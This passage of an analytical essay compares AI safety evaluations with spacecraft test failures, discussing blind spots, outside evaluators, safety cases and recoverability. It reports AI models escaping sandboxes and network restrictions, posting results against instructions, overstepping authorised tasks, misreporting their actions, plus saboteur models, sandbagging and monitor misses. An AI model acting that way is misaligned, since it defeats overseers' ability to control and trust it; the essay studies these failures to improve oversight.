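|---|---|---|
| Grader from another developer | The grader's training and its developer's interests | Public training text, common ideas about what a fault looks like |
| Human spot checks | The judgment of each transcript | The choice of transcripts, if an AI model makes it |
| Blind samples with known answers | The correct answer | The planter's idea of a fault |
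| Outside evaluators with inside access | The employer and the conclusions | Access, funding and often the tools, which depend on the developer |

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A rival has no reason to overlook faults, though it may have some reason to exaggerate them. Because the models were already public, the exercise could not have stopped their release.

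**Human spot checks.** By reading individual transcripts, the researcher in Anthropic's audit found the two saboteurs that the agent's reports had missed. He chose the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour, so he still depended on the agent's scoring. A random sample would avoid that dependence but is inefficient for rare faults. If 21 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage, a person who reads 100 at random has about a 64% chance of seeing any of them. It therefore makes sense to read both high-scoring and randomly chosen transcripts.

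**Blind samples.** Testers can slip transcripts with known answers into a grader's ordinary work. Auditing games test a whole audit in the same way, using models with known faults. This is the only one of the four remedies that directly measures an error rate. But if the same family of models writes and grades the samples, they will tend to contain only faults that the family can recognise.

**Outside evaluators.** On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model cannot catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine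 by chatting with the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be such an evaluator, but Anthropic's 2025 game supports the argument, since only the teams with inside access found the objective.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started receiving this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction.

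Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will fund Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator who could lose a larger contract has the same reason as the developer's own staff to accept a doubtful pass.

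OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Both companies still choose who evaluates them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, and benchmarks that expire unless somebody revalidates them. Different incentives make it less likely that every evaluator would rather not find a fault, but the evaluators may still lack the means to find it. An access agreement doesn't show how many faults they would catch. Anthropic could find out by giving METR its three saboteur models mixed with ordinary ones, without labels, and publishing the result. It would be better if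 another developer planted some of the faults, since METR's staff may learn from their colleagues at Anthropic what Anthropic's faults look like.

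## How far the engineering cases apply to AI evaluations

An argument that carries the lessons of the two spacecraft over to AI needs four premises:

1. Developers base decisions to release AI systems partly on evaluations.
2. An evaluation can be blind to a kind of fault.
3. Further passes on the same evaluation do not reveal the blindness.
4. Some of the resulting failures could not be undone.

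If all four hold, somebody should check the evaluation itself before any release that could do permanent harm, even after a long run of passes. This applies even if evaluations are rarely blind. The Hubble and Mars Polar Lander cases can't show how often this happens, since investigators wrote long reports about them only because they failed. That evidence has to come from AI evaluations, such as the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

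The third premise is the safest, because it follows from the Bayes calculation as long as the test has the same blind spot on every run. The serious objections are to the other three premises, or to the assumption that developers only repeat the same test.

### Earlier comparisons with spacecraft and cars

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares spacecraft with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. His examples are Viking 1 and Mars Observer, not Hubble or Mars Polar Lander. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and no later update could reach it. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter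 orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted.

Neither case involves a faulty test instrument. A vacuum chamber on Earth could have worked perfectly without reproducing eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that people can survive experiments only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, so test conditions always differ from the conditions that matter. He likens this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The comparison directly supports the fourth premise. It also supports a version of the second in which better calibration wouldn't fix the problem.

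An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* compares AI evaluation with Volkswagen's emissions tests. It argues that AI measurements are not external to what they measure, because developers optimise their models for the benchmarks and models can adapt to test conditions without being told to. Hubble illustrates optimising for the test at least as well as Volkswagen does, because Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror to suit its test, although nobody there meant to cheat.

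### How much weight developers give to evaluations

A developer could object that it doesn't treat any test as a certificate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. A model moves from research to employee use and then to public use, with a safety review before each step.

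The first premise is qualified by the word "partly", though, and OpenAI's rules support that qualification. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Evaluations help determine a model's level, so a score that is too low can remove the requirement for a safeguard. The framework also tracked only risks that met certain criteria, one of which was being measurable. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, either of which could make the evaluations of everything else unreliable, did not meet the criteria in that version and were still research topics.

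The other layers also depend on evaluations, because somebody has to check whether they work. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything the system missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that, if it hadn't timed out, would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. Replaying known failures is a sensible positive control, but it tests the monitor only on failures that people had already noticed.

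In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each large round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The proposed guidelines did not cover deployment.

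A safety case gives evaluations a more limited role than a pass threshold does, because a reviewer can ask what each result depends on. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants each case reviewed by several senior managers, any of whom could veto the training run. That is much better than at Perkin-Elmer, where one division manager made the final decision. But the proposed reviewers all work for the company, and one may head the research department that wants the run.

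OpenAI also proposed tracking everything a misaligned model had helped produce, including training data and grades for other models. This would let the company discard results that depended on a faulty grader, as the lander's engineers should have discarded the results of the leg test.

### Whether use reveals what evaluations miss

Mars Polar Lander had only one landing, so anything people learned from it came too late to save the spacecraft. People use an AI model many times, so a fault that the evaluations missed may appear while it is still harmless. This is probably the best objection to the comparison, because it offers a way around the third premise. Repeating a test that can't detect a fault won't reveal it, but ordinary use might, because it tests the model in a different way.

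OpenAI describes a case in which this worked. It had trained a model for tasks lasting many hours and given some employees monitored access. For one task, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results publicly. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from them, retrained the model and restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention.

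The same case supports the second premise, since OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour. It also bears on an argument between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability*, a reader collected earlier replies to him by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith. Christiano expected to learn a lot from trial and error. Marks thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they could do it competently, leaving some chances to correct them. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but not that they will learn enough. Commenters on both sides recognised that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

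OpenAI's experience is mixed evidence. Tests of earlier models would not have revealed the persistence that let a later model escape its sandbox, so little of what was learned from one model applied to the next. But the company says that evaluations based on the incidents did lead to safer behaviour in use. Neither observation is much evidence about a system that could do irreparable harm the first time it fails.

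Feedback also has to reach people who can act on it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI published its first six reports of misaligned behaviour in September 2026, the earliest about a case from October 2025. The company warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. It had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found monitoring after release underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

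An evaluation built from past incidents also stops being an independent check once a developer trains a model on it, because it then shapes the model as the null corrector shaped the Hubble mirror. OpenAI's claim of safer behaviour is stronger than a pass on such an evaluation because it refers to actual use. To keep an independent check before release, a developer could use some of the incidents only for testing.

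### The release that OpenAI stopped

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is evidence against the suspicion that developers run evaluations only to justify decisions they have already made. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it failed the company's internal standards because it did not always tell users accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

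Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Pausing the release therefore meant giving up an improvement that customers would probably have liked. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality both favored the pause, so the decision is weaker evidence of what would happen with a model that was unsafe in some way customers never noticed.

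A month earlier OpenAI had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. That order is reasonable, but it relies on the larger run producing a model that behaves like those from the smaller runs.

These decisions show that OpenAI's tests can detect some faults and that the company will act on them, but not that the tests can detect other faults. Perkin-Elmer's reflective null corrector also revealed many errors during polishing, but it didn't reveal the one it had caused.

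What happens after a rejection matters too. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to thezvi's quotations from the Wall Street Journal. Suppose, with invented figures, that every new version still has a certain fault and that the evaluation misses it 10% of the time, independently for each version. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is

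1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A pass on the fifth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, unless the developer knows what it changed and why that should have removed the fault. Retraining may well remove the fault, in which case the calculation no longer applies. A new evaluation that played no part in the earlier rejections would help show whether it did.

### Testing without an agreed specification

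Anyone with a sound instrument could measure how far Hubble's mirror was from its specified shape. Safe behaviour has no such specification, and sensible people may disagree about whether a model should have refused a request. No laboratory has a perfectly safe model to compare others with, so evaluations of safety as a whole cannot be calibrated in the strict sense.

The comparison with Hubble is weaker here because AI evaluations can disagree without either being wrong, whereas at least one of Perkin-Elmer's instruments had to be wrong when they disagreed about the mirror. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's honeypot test, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, as Mint reports. The two tests used different tasks and environments, so both results may be correct. People who rely on evaluations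 still need to know where each model misbehaves, and averaging the results into one safety score would hide that. Issues in Science and Technology recommends separate measures for this reason.

People can specify particular faults even without a general standard. An evaluator can compare a model's report to the user with the log of its actions. If the instructions were clear, the evaluator can also judge fairly definitely whether the model did only what it was permitted to do. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in both areas, and planted faults can be used to test an evaluation of either.

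OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 partly by comparing it with its predecessor. This comparison doesn't need an absolute standard, just as a cook can tell which of two bags is heavier on scales that read 50 grams too high. But it can't show that the predecessor was safe, and it may miss a fault that both models share.

A precise measure would not solve the problem either if it measured the wrong thing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits on AI capability, and that companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds each limit. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity has an exact mathematical definition, but it measures ability, not safety. OpenAI's chief scientist,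 Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If regulators adopted such a measure, it would need the same scrutiny as a null corrector.

### Why NASA could repair Hubble

In December 1993 astronauts installed two devices that compensated for the flaw in Hubble's mirror. One was a new camera, the Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2, with the correction built into its optics. The other, COSTAR, corrected the light for three other instruments. Every instrument installed later had built-in correction, so COSTAR eventually became unnecessary, and astronauts brought it back to Earth in 2009.

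The Hubble repair compensated for the mirror's error without changing the mirror. Engineers could build optics with the opposite error because the original error was constant and they could determine it closely enough, partly from the preserved null corrector. Astronauts could also reach the telescope, and it did no damage before the repair. Astronomers lost more than three years of sharp pictures, but the telescope remained intact.

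The other spacecraft lacked at least one of these advantages.

| Case | When people noticed | Could they still correct it? | Evidence of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | About two months after launch | Yes, astronauts could reach it | The preserved null corrector and the star images |
| Viking 1 | When contact stopped | No, the faulty update had cut off later ones | The update itself |
| Mars Observer | When contact stopped | No | A best guess from the ground |
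| Mars Polar Lander | When no signal came from the surface | No | Ground tests, but no data from the descent |
| OpenAI's long-running model | During limited internal use | Yes, OpenAI could pause access | Records of the model's actions |

### When an AI failure could be undone

A model that runs on its developer's own computers resembles Hubble in some ways. The developer can switch it off, and a correction reaches every user at once. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express. Such records could help investigators find the source of a fault, as the preserved corrector in Danbury did. The developer loses most of these advantages if it publishes the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies.

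However, a good record doesn't guarantee an equally good repair. Engineers could describe Hubble's error with a single number, the conic constant. A model's fault may have no such simple description, and training away the visible symptoms can leave the cause in place, as the auditing games suggest. Sometimes the cause is easier to find, as when OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training that ability helped them keep behaving as intended for longer.

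Speed matters as much as access. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion described the problem as a contest between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. Put as a formula, a failure is recoverable only if

time to notice + time to stop it < time until the harm is permanent

Mars Polar Lander's fall lasted 2.3 seconds, far less than a radio signal needs to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody on Earth could have intervened. OpenAI has more time to stop a model, but perhaps not enough. In August it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert about a likely critical security violation, Help Net Security reports. On 20 September a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and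 a half hours later, according to Mint. The earlier long-running model had found a way out of its sandbox in an hour.

OpenAI quickly closed the harmless GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries later cited it. Closing the post would have been no more effective if it had contained a stolen password or instructions for a weapon. Whether people can undo a failure therefore depends on what leaves the developer's control as well as on whether they can still switch off the model.

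OpenAI accepts some version of the fourth premise. Its 2025 framework gives priority to severe harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". According to InfoCom, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue in OpenAI's recent proposal that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Most failures of present models are much smaller, and developers have contained and studied many of them. Staged release works well for such failures. It works less well as models get better at escaping sandboxes or hiding what they have done, because these abilities delay the discovery of a fault and interfere with its correction. A developer that plans to rely on feedback after release therefore has to show beforehand that it can still notice and stop a failure in time, and the evidence for that will again come partly from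 evaluations.
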